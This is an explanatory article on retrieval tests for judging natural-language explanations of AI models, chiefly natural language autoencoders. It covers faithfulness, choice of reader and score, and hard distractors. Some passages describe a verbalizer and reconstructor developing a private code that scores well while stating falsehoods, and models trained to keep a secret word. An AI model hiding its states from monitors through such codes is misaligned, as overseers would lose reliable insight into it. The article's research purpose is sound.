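# Retrieval among distractors as a test of natural-language explanations

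## What the retrieval test asks of an explanation

A retrieval test is a way to evaluate ordinary-language explanations of AI models. The tester shows a reader one explanation and several candidate inputs, and the reader tries to identify the input the explanation came from. That input is called the source input, the wrong candidates are distractors, and the whole set of candidates is a lineup. The reader can be a person, a language model or an embedding model (a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers). If the reader keeps picking the source input, the explanation probably contains information that identifies it. Whether that makes it a good explanation depends on what it explains and what people want to learn from it.

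### Three kinds of explanation

Researchers use language models to write explanations of single outputs, parts of a model, and momentary internal states. The source input differs in each case.

A rationale explains one output. For example, a model that labels a product review negative might add that the battery died within a week. The review is the source input, meaning the text the model was responding to. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report that such rationales are more convincing than other kinds of explanation but are not guaranteed to describe the model accurately.

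A description of a neuron or feature covers a part of the model. A neuron is a unit of the network that takes high values on some texts and low values on others. A feature is a similar unit that researchers extract with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. To describe either, researchers collect the passages on which it takes its highest values and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Feldhus and Kopf trace the method to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. In an example from the survey by Feldhus and Kopf, one passage is about childhood memories and another about a rewarding career, and the description is "Personal experiences or opinions". The source input for such a description is the whole collection of passages.

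A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it computes an activation, a vector (a long list of numbers) that depends on all the text up to that token. A description of an activation is meant to put into words what the numbers at that one layer and position encode. Its source input is either the text up to that token or the activation itself, and a tester can use either as the candidate.

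### How a natural language autoencoder works

Activations are hard to describe because nobody has a set of them with correct descriptions attached. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) address this by converting an activation into a description and then back into an activation. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that because no one can directly check whether a description is accurate, the method trains a second model to reconstruct the activation from the description, and counts the description as good if the reconstruction matches the original.

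A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation, in the slot where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor gets only that description and outputs a vector. The score is the squared distance between this vector and the original activation, so lower is better. During training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives more reward for those that bring the reconstructor's vector closer to it. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to map descriptions back to their activations.

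Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both halves on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. In later training, they penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from how it wrote after that first stage. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. Their NLAs reached about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries alone and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

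The same researchers point out that nothing in this objective forces the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. The verbalizer can therefore score well without explaining much, and two ways of doing so matter for retrieval tests. The first is text inversion, in which the verbalizer recovers the words of the input and restates them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, note that repeating the context verbatim would satisfy the training objective. The second is a private code, in which the verbalizer uses wording that the reconstructor has learned to rely on, even though its ordinary meaning is false of the input.

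NLA descriptions are in English and usually get the topic right, but the details are much less reliable. For example, one NLA described a text about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text never mentions.

### Faithful to what?

The standard terms for this problem come from work on rationales. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It becomes good at producing convincing explanations, but nothing ties them to the model's actual decision. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), says explicitly that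 an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

Being correct about the world isn't enough either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) infers from a similar definition by Camburu that a perfectly sound explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. For example, the battery in the product review may really have died within a week, but the model may have reacted only to the one-star rating.

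Researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they use proxies, such as retrieval tests, that each rely on their own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that judgments of faithfulness can change with the task and the model, and that validating them remains an open problem.

For descriptions of activations there is an extra complication, because such a description could be faithful to several different things. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates them roughly as follows:

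- Faithfulness to the input means that the claims are true of the text. "The user asks about trademark compliance" is a claim of this sort, and anyone with the transcript can check it.
- Faithfulness to the activation means that the vector really encodes what the description attributes to it. An activation need not retain every detail of the text before it, so a claim can be true of the text and have no basis in the activation.
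- Faithfulness to the model's processing means that the description is right about what the model computes, plans or intends on the way to its output. Most of what people want from monitoring is here.

Two similar experiments show how easy it is to confuse facts about the text with facts about what the model would have done otherwise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from a run of about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square was always on the correct answer or always on a wrong one, and the NLA's description had to reveal which, a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing put the square on the correct answer 30 times and then, in a final question, on a wrong one. When the model got that last question wrong, they tried to tell from the description whether the square was the reason. They established the true answer by removing the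 misleading square and checking whether the model's choice changed. Reading the questions would not reveal this, because it depends on what the model would have done without the square.

### A small example

The following example is invented. A language model reads this sentence, and a verbalizer describes the activation at the last word:

> The bakery on Mill Street closed in March after its oven failed, and the owner is now suing the repair firm.

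Suppose the description is: "News item about a small food business. Equipment breakdown, closure, lawsuit. Probably continues with details of the claim." A reader sees it beside one of two lineups of four candidates.

| Candidate | Lineup with unrelated distractors | Lineup with near-identical distractors |
|---|---|---|
| A (source) | The bakery on Mill Street closed in March after its oven failed, and the owner is now suing the repair firm. | The bakery on Mill Street closed in March after its oven failed, and the owner is now suing the repair firm. |
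| B | Rain will clear from the west by Thursday evening. | The bakery on Mill Street closed in May after its oven failed, and the owner is now suing the repair firm. |
| C | The visitors equalised in the last minute and won on penalties. | The bakery on Mill Street closed in March after its freezer failed, and the owner is now suing the repair firm. |
| D | Hold the reset button for ten seconds until the light turns green. | The bakery on Mill Street closed in March after its oven failed, and the repair firm is now suing the owner. |

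With unrelated distractors, the reader picks A at once, and the word "lawsuit" alone would be enough. With near-identical distractors, the same description fits all four sentences equally well, so the reader can only guess, with a one in four chance of being right. To tell these sentences apart, the reader needs the month, the appliance and who is suing whom, as well as the topic and general kind of text.

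If the description had been about a café owner suing a landlord over a broken boiler, every specific in it would be false of the source, but it would still match the source best in the easy lineup.

The easy lineup tests identification, which means picking out the input an explanation belongs to from among unrelated inputs. The hard lineup comes close to testing discrimination, which means telling a true account of an input from a closely matched false one. Denamganaï tests discrimination directly. The candidates are short accounts of a conversation, one true and the others each false in one or two claims.

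*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* reports a test of this general form. Chalnev independently built a system similar to an NLA and tested whether its descriptions were specific enough to identify the activations they described. The system described each of 1,000 activations, the reconstructor turned each description back into a vector, and Chalnev looked for the nearest activation in the pool. This was the original activation 95.7% of the time, and the original was among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. But for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the same system described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev thinks the retrieval score mostly confirms that the round trip works and is little evidence of whether the descriptions are good.

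### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher David Lewis described the situation underlying this test in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender sees the state of the world but can only produce signs, while a receiver sees only the signs but can act. Both do well when the act suits the state. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, retell Lewis's example of Paul Revere, the American revolutionary. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea, and Revere would prepare the matching defence.

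Two lanterns could just as well have meant land, provided both men knew it. This makes the code a convention in Lewis's sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sums up as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The two sides don't have to be rational or even have minds, because natural selection and reinforcement learning can also stabilise such codes, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain. A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could therefore develop their own code.

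Lewis's model also covers signs that carry too little information. A sexton who hung one lantern every night would tell Revere nothing. Partial pooling is the intermediate case, in which the sender uses distinct signs for some states and a single sign for several others. The bakery description is an example, because it separates lawsuits from football but groups March with May.

Machine-learning researchers turned the model into what they call a referential game. In the version that Lazaridou and colleagues use in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), a speaker sees a target object and composes a message from initially meaningless symbols. A listener then has to pick the target out from among distractors, and the two share the reward. *ELCC* (2024), which collects the languages that emerge from such experiments, counts 43 papers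 with minor variations on the signalling game. It names two main subtypes: discrimination games, in which the listener chooses among candidates, as in the 2018 paper, and reconstruction games, in which the listener has to rebuild the target from the message without seeing any candidates.

Denamganaï points out that NLA training is a reconstruction game. The verbalizer is the speaker, the reconstructor is the listener, and a description never has to rule anything out. A retrieval test uses messages from that game in a discrimination game, often with a listener who had no part in the training.

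*ReferentialGym* (2020) names the variants of these games, and Denamganaï uses five of their features to describe the NLA setting. Two of the five are relevant to how a retrieval test chooses its candidates. The first is whether the speaker can see the distractors. A speaker who can see them can mention the detail that sets the target apart, but a verbalizer is given only the target activation. The second is where the distractors come from, which determines how specific a message must be. A coarse message is enough to pick out the target from random distractors, but when the distractors differ from it in a single detail, the message has to include that detail.

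*Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the objective of such games into two parts, that each message refers to a unique input and that the speaker and listener interpret messages alike. Likewise, a reader in a retrieval test may pick the wrong candidate because the description fits several candidates, or because the reader understood its words differently from the verbalizer.

### From a correct pick to a faithful explanation

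People who run a retrieval test usually want to conclude something about faithfulness. For a description of an activation, the argument has to go through these steps:

1. The reader picks the source input more often than chance. This is the observation, and it needs only enough lineups to be stable.
2. The reader picked it because of the explanation. *Needs checking:* the right candidate may stand out without any explanation, for instance by being longer than the distractors.
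3. The reader relied on the ordinary meaning of the explanation. *Needs checking:* a rare word that appears in both texts could be enough, and so could a private code if the reader is the reconstructor.
4. The claims in the explanation are true of the source input, so the explanation is faithful to the input. *Needs checking:* the café owner with the broken boiler gets this far in the easy lineup.
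5. The activation encodes what the explanation attributes to it, so the explanation is faithful to the activation. *Needs checking:* a verbalizer is itself a language model and can reason onward from what it finds. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* gives the case of an activation from the middle of a calculation, where the verbalizer might guess the problem and solve it while writing.
6. The model uses that information in the way the explanation describes, so the explanation is faithful to the model's processing. *Needs checking:* Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description on which a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be all anyone needs to find the state, which leaves the part about the decision untested.

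The argument is slightly different for the other kinds of explanation. A rationale doesn't describe an activation, so the argument skips step 5 and goes directly from the review to the reasons for the label. For a neuron, step 4 is about what a group of passages have in common, and step 5 is about whether the neuron responds to that shared property or to something else that tends to occur with it.

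## Choosing the candidates, the reader and the score

The designer of a retrieval test has to choose which candidates to include, who reads the explanation and how to score the answers. Two tests that differ in these choices can measure quite different things, even if readers score 95% on both.

### The candidates

In the bakery example, the candidates were source texts. The table shows what the right candidate would be in that format and in four others.

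| Candidates | Right candidate in the bakery example | What a correct pick is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | The sentence about the bakery | The description fits this text better than the others |
| Activations | The vector at the sentence's last word | The description leads back to this vector |
| Continuations | The next few dozen words of the article | The description helps to predict what comes next |
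| Short accounts | "A bakery owner is taking a repair firm to court" | The description supports this statement over its rivals |
| Explanations (reversed) | The description itself, beside descriptions of other inputs | This description fits the text better than the others do |

The test is easiest to understand when the candidates are source texts. Each text should end at the token whose activation the verbalizer described, which is where Denamganaï cuts conversations off. The weakness of this format is that text inversion scores very well. A description that quoted the bakery sentence word for word would let the reader pick the right text from every lineup, however hard, but would add nothing to the sentence itself.

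When the candidates are activations, something, usually the reconstructor, has to turn the description back into a vector. Chalnev's search through 1,000 activations worked this way and scored 95.7%, against a chance level of 0.1%. Chalnev was cautious about that score, and another of Chalnev's results supports the caution. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the exact answer, although a simple classifier trained on the activations could identify its first digit every time. So a system can do almost perfectly at retrieval and still leave out information that is clearly in the activation. Denamganaï says roughly that choosing among activations tests which activation a description belongs to, not what is true of that activation.

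Continuations look like a stronger test, because the right answer lies beyond the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this format for Anthropic's NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the Claude NLAs scored about 93–98%, but Anthropic has not released the evaluation code. Lek and colleagues ran their own version on 500 documents, computing the activation at the last token of an opening passage from each. The reader, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saw only the NLA's description of that activation and ten possible continuations, one of which was the real next 32 tokens. With the NLAs Anthropic had released for four open models, the reader chose correctly 96.6–99.0% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

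These scores are weak evidence that the descriptions are true. In descriptions from the same four NLAs, the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims that Lek and colleagues could check against it. For one of the models, Gemma-3-12B, they also trained one NLA with the standard reward and another with a reward they designed. The new reward lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, but the continuation score was 96.2% for both NLAs.

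A few things probably make the continuation test so easy. If the wrong continuations come from unrelated documents, the topic alone will usually be enough to identify the right one. Many NLA descriptions also speculate openly about the next words, because the summaries on which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained NLAs came from a prompt asking which features of a text a model would use to predict what comes next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five of their evaluations, and they use the scores only to compare NLAs with each other, especially over the course of training. Lek and colleagues used the rest of the document as the correct continuation, so their test is about what the document's author wrote next, which may not be what the model would have written.

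Short accounts allow the most control, since the tester can write them to be true or false in a particular respect. Denamganaï distinguishes an account's provenance (whether it came from the conversation in question) from its truth. If the distractors are accounts of other conversations, the test measures provenance. Such a distractor may happen to be true of the source conversation ("the user asks for help with an essay" fits many conversations), and the reader then loses a point for choosing a true statement. The test measures truth only when every candidate comes from the same conversation and the distractors contain deliberate errors.

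The last format reverses the test by presenting one input with several explanations. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use it to evaluate a method that splits a neuron's weights into components, each standing for one concept, and describes each component in words. They sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in two models. For each neuron, they took 100 of the 1,000 texts that activated it most strongly and found the component that best matched each text. A language model then saw the text and five descriptions, one of the matching component and four of components from other neurons, and had to choose the one that best explained why the neuron had responded. It chose correctly for 49–60% of the texts, depending on the model and layer. With descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features, it was correct for 36–49%. Chance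 is 20%.

Avrahamy and colleagues call this score completeness, since it shows how much of a neuron's behaviour its components cover together. That seems a reasonable use of the score, but the language model is given only the text, not the neuron, so it can only pick the description that best suits the text. A description that fits the topic gets full credit even if the neuron was responding to the punctuation. In this format the score also depends on the wrong descriptions, because a mediocre description will beat four that are unrelated to the text.

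### The reader

The co-trained reconstructor is the reader most favorable to a verbalizer. It turns the description z into a vector R(z), and the test ranks the candidates by their cosine similarity to R(z), which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the candidates are activations, the test compares R(z) with each of them directly. If they are texts, the reconstructor also converts each candidate c into a vector, and the score is cos(R(z), R(c)). Denamganaï introduced this second version. It is easy to confuse with cos(R(c), h), which compares a candidate with the activation h itself. That score doesn't involve the description, so it can serve as a reference but can't test the description.

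The reconstructor has two advantages over any outside reader. It may share a private code with the verbalizer, and because it began as a copy of the model under study, it already turns text into activations much as that model does. A person may therefore not do as well with descriptions that score well with the reconstructor. A bad score is more informative, because it can't be explained by the reader's unfamiliarity with the verbalizer's conventions. Denamganaï also tests the same descriptions with the reconstructor of a different NLA, which was not trained with that verbalizer.

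The reconstructor tends to miss whether individual claims are true. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstruction score "compares vectors rather than claims". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that, on average, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But they call the reconstructor a weak verifier because the results for single texts were so noisy. Short candidates may also cause problems, because the reconstructor was trained only on full-length descriptions.

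An off-the-shelf embedding model works the same way, with its own vectors in place of the reconstructor's. It takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and had no part in the training, so it can't have learned a private code. Denamganaï has some evidence that it loses only some details, even though it compresses a whole text into one vector. The lineups used distractors that differed from the truth in one or two claims. With an embedding of the full conversation as the evidence, the model closed 81% of the gap between its score with unrelated evidence and a perfect score. The figure dropped to 60% when the true account was paraphrased. So an embedding model can detect altered claims, but it also responds to shared wording, and a tester who uses one should also try paraphrased candidates.

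An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. The order of the texts depends on the candidates. A short account should follow from a good description, but a full source text contains far more than any description, so the description should follow from it. Entailment models are also strict and sometimes erratic. Using NLA descriptions, Denamganaï's model reached a lineup AUC of only 0.526 on easy lineups, where chance is 0.5 and a language model reading the same descriptions reached 0.857. It reached 0.772 when given the conversation itself, so the lineups were not too hard for it. It probably fails on descriptions that are partly false, because very little strictly follows from a text with the wrong names in it. The same model also gave a 97.6% probability that an account involving "time-traveling" followed from one involving "reality-shifting",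 but it got the answer right when Denamganaï shortened both sentences to the clause that differed.

A language model tolerates more errors. It can match a description of Sarah giving away marbles to a problem about Alice giving away apples, which is useful for retrieval but means that false details are barely penalised. It may also have memorised text that an ordinary reader wouldn't know, so a description that identifies a famous speech may be enough for it to recognise the next line. The order of the candidates can also affect its choice. When Denamganaï showed a small model pairs of true accounts, it gave the first one an average probability of 0.69 and chose the same account in both orders only 28% of the time. The usual remedy is to shuffle the candidates or to ask in both orders, as Lek and colleagues did in their two-way comparisons. A model may also favour text from its own family.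 Denamganaï chose a reader from a different family than the model that wrote the accounts, and then found that readers from the writer's family did no better.

If the explanations are meant for people, people are the readers that matter most. They have no private code and no memory of billions of web pages. But they are slow and expensive, and they may miss something because they don't know the subject or have already read forty descriptions. Denamganaï needed too many judgments to use people, so a language model stood in for them. This is a sensible compromise, but the result is established only for language-model readers until somebody checks a sample with people.

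### The score

Suppose a lineup has N candidates and the reader puts the right one at rank r. Each of these scores is an average over lineups:

| Score | What one lineup contributes | Chance level | Chance with 9 candidates | Chance with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 if r = 1, otherwise 0 | 1/N | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Recall at k | 1 if r ≤ k, otherwise 0 | k/N | 0.333 (k = 3) | 0.003 (k = 3) |
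| Mean reciprocal rank | 1/r | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N | 0.314 | 0.007 |
| Lineup AUC | (N − r)/(N − 1) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For example, say the right candidate comes 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 9th in four lineups of nine candidates. Top-1 accuracy is 0.25 and recall at 3 is 0.75. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/9)/4, or 0.49. The lineup AUC is (1 + 0.75 + 0.875 + 0)/4, or 0.66.

Lineup AUC is the share of distractors that the right candidate outscores, with a tie counting as half. (The formula in the table assumes no ties.) AUC stands for "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups without a fixed threshold. The main advantage of lineup AUC is that chance is 0.5 for any lineup size, so a tester who has eight good distractors for one item and five for another can average the two scores.

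Lineup AUC is a poor choice for large pools. If the right activation ranked 50th out of 1,000 every time, the lineup AUC would be 0.95, while top-1 accuracy and recall at 5 would both be zero. Recall at k and mean reciprocal rank are more informative for a search like Chalnev's. Denamganaï also points out that comparing candidates within each lineup in effect lets the reader use a different threshold for every conversation. A monitor in real use would need a single threshold for all conversations. A good lineup AUC therefore shows that the information is there, but not whether a fixed threshold could exploit it.

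Some tests give the reader no list of candidates. Bazzani and Mossing used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. A language model read the NLA's description and made three guesses at the word, and it succeeded if one was correct. This resembles recall at 3, but the guesses could be any words, so the chance level is not k/N. The tester would have to measure it, for example by having the reader guess from descriptions of other models' activations.

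Language models and people often name one candidate and leave the rest unranked. To convert a single pick into a lineup AUC, Denamganaï treats the unnamed candidates as tied. Take a lineup of nine, with eight distractors:

- If the pick is right, the right candidate beats all eight distractors and earns 8/8, or 1.
- If the pick is wrong, the right candidate loses to the one that the reader named and ties with the other seven. It earns 7 × ½ = 3.5 out of 8, or 0.4375.

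A reader who is right in a share p of lineups therefore gets

AUC = p + 0.4375(1 − p).

A random guesser has p = 1/9, which gives exactly 0.5. In a lineup with K distractors, a wrong pick scores (K − 1)/(2K).

Denamganaï argues that this makes single picks comparable with full rankings. The chance level is the same, but the range isn't, because a reader who makes single picks and is always wrong still gets 0.4375. A reader who always ranks the right candidate second of nine gets an AUC of 0.875 by submitting the full ranking, but 0.4375 by naming just a first choice. A language model that picks can therefore look worse than an embedding model that ranks, even if it matches descriptions to candidates just as well. It is safer to compare such readers on top-1 accuracy, or to have the language model rank all the candidates.

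### The floor and the normalised gain

All these chance levels assume that nothing in the lineup gives the answer away, which is often false when the distractors are edited copies of the right candidate. In the near-identical bakery lineup, for example, three of the four sentences have March, three have the oven and three have the owner suing, but only the right one has all three. A reader who noticed this could pick the right sentence without any description.

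Denamganaï's solution is to measure the giveaway. The tester keeps every lineup as it is, gives the reader the explanation of some other item, and computes the score again. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor. The normalised gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right explanation closes:

normalised gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

In Denamganaï's experiment, a language model reading NLA descriptions had a lineup AUC of 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. The gain is (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563) = 0.052/0.437, or about 12%. If every lineup had nine candidates (many had fewer), the reader would have picked correctly about 32% of the time with the right description and 22% with the wrong one. Chance is 11%, so roughly half of the reader's margin over chance did not depend on having the right description. Computing the gain from these two accuracies,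 before rounding, also gives 12%. When a reader makes single picks from lineups of one size, the gain is the same whether it is computed from top-1 accuracy or lineup AUC.

The gain is 0 when the explanation doesn't help, 1 when the reader becomes perfect, and negative when the right explanation does worse than a borrowed one. Ranking readers by gain can reverse their order by raw score. One of Denamganaï's readers scored 0.721, but its floor was 0.699, so its gain was only 7%. Another scored only 0.526, hardly better than a coin toss, but its floor was 0.424, so its gain was 18%. When the floor is close to 1, there is little room for improvement, so small errors in the score or the floor change the gain a lot.

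The choice of borrowed explanation affects the floor. Lek and colleagues compared three conditions on questions with two possible answers: the right explanation, no explanation, and the explanation of a closely related text for which the other answer was correct. In their example, one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. Without an explanation, the reader was at chance. For fully trained NLAs, the right explanation raised the probability the reader gave to the correct answer by a factor of about 1.4–1.6, on a geometric average, while the near-miss explanation cut it by a factor of about 2.5–6.4. Most of the difference between the two therefore came from the wrong explanation lowering the probability. Borrowing explanations from near neighbours will thus give a lower floor and a larger gain than borrowing from unrelated items. Borrowing from a distractor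 in the lineup has the same effect, so the explanation should come from an item outside the lineup. Running the test with no explanation as well is an easy check.

In the reversed format, where the reader chooses among explanations, the tester substitutes another input and keeps the same explanations. This would show, for instance, whether the reader simply prefers the longest description. Avrahamy and colleagues instead compare their results with the 20% chance level. Their descriptions achieve 36–50% of the possible improvement from chance to a perfect score, and those based on sparse autoencoders achieve 20–36%.

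The floor can't detect one kind of shortcut, where the reader relies on knowing the right answers. In another of Denamganaï's tests, the reader had to say whether a hint had changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The hints that changed the answer all pointed to wrong options, and the others usually pointed to the right one, so on one set of questions a reader who knew the right answers could have scored 0.82 without learning anything about the model. Shuffling the evidence doesn't expose this, because it also removes the question, and the reader then can't use that knowledge. Denamganaï had to build separate sets of questions in which every hint pointed to a wrong option.

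## Choosing distractors that are hard enough

As the two bakery lineups showed, the distractors determine which information an explanation needs to contain, and this matters more than the total amount. Denamganaï measures how informative a description is by taking minus the logarithm of the share of activations it is true of, which in base 2 gives a number of bits. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation and carries 0 bits. A description that is true of one activation in 50 carries log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Picking one candidate out of ten takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The second description carries more than that, but it helps only if the distractors differ from the source in the respect it mentions.

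### Five levels of difficulty

Distractors can range from random texts to copies of the source with one fact changed. The table gives an example of each level for the sentence about the bakery that closed in March after its oven failed and whose owner is suing the repair firm.

| Level | Example of a distractor | What the explanation needs to mention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Simmer the lentils until they are soft, then add the spinach. | Almost anything true |
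| Same genre | The council has approved a new cycle lane along the river. | The topic |
| Same topic | A florist in the old town closed in June after the landlord doubled the rent. | The kind of business, or why it closed |
| Nearest neighbour | A pizzeria on Mill Street is suing the firm that serviced its oven, after a fire in the kitchen. | That the business closed, or that it was a bakery |
| Minimal edit | The bakery on Mill Street closed in May after its oven failed, and the owner is now suing the repair firm. | The month |

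With the description from the earlier example ("News item about a small food business. Equipment breakdown, closure, lawsuit"), the reader can easily pick the correct candidate at the first three levels. At the fourth, the reader succeeds mainly because of the word "closure", and at the fifth, the reader has to guess.

A tester can find distractors for the first four levels in a pool of existing texts, but has to write the minimal edits. Denamganaï describes constructed distractors by how much of the wording changed and how much of what the original asserted is no longer true. An account of a different conversation differs greatly from the original in both. A paraphrase changes most of the words and none of the facts. The rival accounts that Denamganaï made by editing one or two claims change few words but a set number of facts. Swapping words mechanically is unreliable because it guarantees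 a change of wording but not a change of fact. If the tester replaced "firm" with "company" in the bakery sentence, no honest description could tell the two versions apart.

Harder distractors aren't always better. An activation may not retain the month a bakery closed, in which case even a perfect description of it would fail at the last level. The month may also be irrelevant to the person who wants the explanation. Someone monitoring a model for deception would learn more from edits that change who is being misled, or about what. If every explanation scores at chance, the test can't rank them.

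### What an explanation scores if it names only the topic

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 passages, 20 on each of 50 topics. If an explanation gives only the right topic, the reader rules out every passage on another topic and guesses among the remaining 20.

In the first test, the tester draws nine distractors at random from the other 999 passages. Only 19 of these are on the source's topic, so most lineups contain none of them:

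| Same-topic distractors in the lineup | How often this happens | Reader's chance of being right | Contribution to top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 1 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 1/2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1/3 | 0.4% |
| 3 or more | 0.05% | 1/4 or less | 0.01% |

The contributions add up to about 92%. The figure in the first row is the probability that all nine draws miss the 19 passages:

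(980/999) × (979/998) × … × (972/991) = 0.841.

In the second test, all nine distractors are on the source's topic. The explanation fits all ten candidates equally well, so top-1 accuracy is 10%. The explanation, the reader and the number of candidates are the same in both tests.

An accuracy of about 92% therefore needs a description of the distractors. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on steering vectors for 334 known concepts. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A language model read eight texts that an NLA had produced from a vector and chose the concept from ten candidates. It was right 92.8% of the time. If the nine wrong concepts were unrelated to the right one, the texts only had to convey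 the general area. The test could still distinguish good methods from bad ones, because the model was right only 61.4% of the time when it read passages found by searching a large corpus instead.

Explanations that are true but name only a broad category are common. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features from two language models. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, and 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. Identifying one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits, but the labels supplied only 6.65 on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as guessing among about seven features.

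The counts may exaggerate the problem a little, since the features came from different layers and two different models, and nothing suggests the labellers were trying to tell them all apart. But they still show that a correct label needn't identify its feature. McCann proposes using similar features as the distractors. For each feature, the tester finds the neighbours that fire on the most similar sets of texts. A language model then reads the description and two texts, one on which only the described feature fires and one on which only a neighbour does, and has to score the first higher. If the label fits both features equally well, the model would be right about half the time. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as the usual check, with eight neighbours per feature and four pairs of texts per neighbour.

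### Mining and cleaning hard distractors

Writing distractors by hand is slow, so researchers usually mine them, which means searching a pool for texts that resemble the right answer. For a retrieval test, the procedure has four steps:

1. Embed every source text in the pool with a text-embedding model. Cut all the texts to a similar length first.
2. For each source, list the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
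3. Remove neighbours that are also right answers, and replace them with the next ones on the list.
4. Give a reader the source and check that it can solve the lineup.

The third step is necessary because the best-matching wrong answers are sometimes correct. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) uses the term "false negatives" for passages that are relevant to a query but not labelled as relevant. They are a well-known problem in training search systems because the model is penalised for correct predictions. In a retrieval test, the equivalent is a distractor that the explanation also describes accurately.

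The simplest precaution is to skip the closest neighbours. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested skipping between 0 and 100 of them, in steps of ten, and got the best results from skipping ten. That number came from training a search system on the paper's own data, so a tester shouldn't simply copy it. Skipping also throws away good distractors along with the bad ones.

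A more accurate way is to have a language model judge each neighbour. In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), a cheap model scans all the pairs and a more expensive one rechecks those it flags. This saves money, but the second model never sees the false negatives that the first one misses. The study compares three ways of dealing with the ones it finds, which would have different effects in a retrieval test:

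- Dropping the whole item leaves a sample of unusually distinctive sources, which makes the test easier.
- Dropping only the distractor makes the lineup smaller, unless the tester replaces it.
- Counting the distractor as a second right answer raises the chance level, for example from 10% to 20% in a lineup of ten.

Replacing the distractor is usually best. If a source has too few suitable neighbours, the tester can have a language model write some, as *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* did when fewer than 30 were left.

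Removing every distractor that the explanation truly describes favors vague explanations, because they describe more of the distractors. The topic-only explanation, for example, truly describes all 19 of the other passages on its topic. If the tester removes them, only passages on other topics remain, and the explanation scores 100%. It is safer for the judge to work from a full account of the source, written by someone who has read it, and to remove a candidate only if that account fits it too. The tester can then use the same lineups for every explanation, and can measure an explanation's vagueness directly by counting how many of the remaining distractors it truly describes.

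The fourth step catches lineups that no explanation could solve. When the candidates are short accounts, the reader can have the source text. When the candidates are source texts, the reader should get a thorough paraphrase instead, because giving them the source text would reduce the task to matching identical strings. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran a similar check. They showed the judge labelled texts about the right concept in place of a method's output, and it picked the concept 99.4% of the time, so few of the lineups can have been unsolvable.

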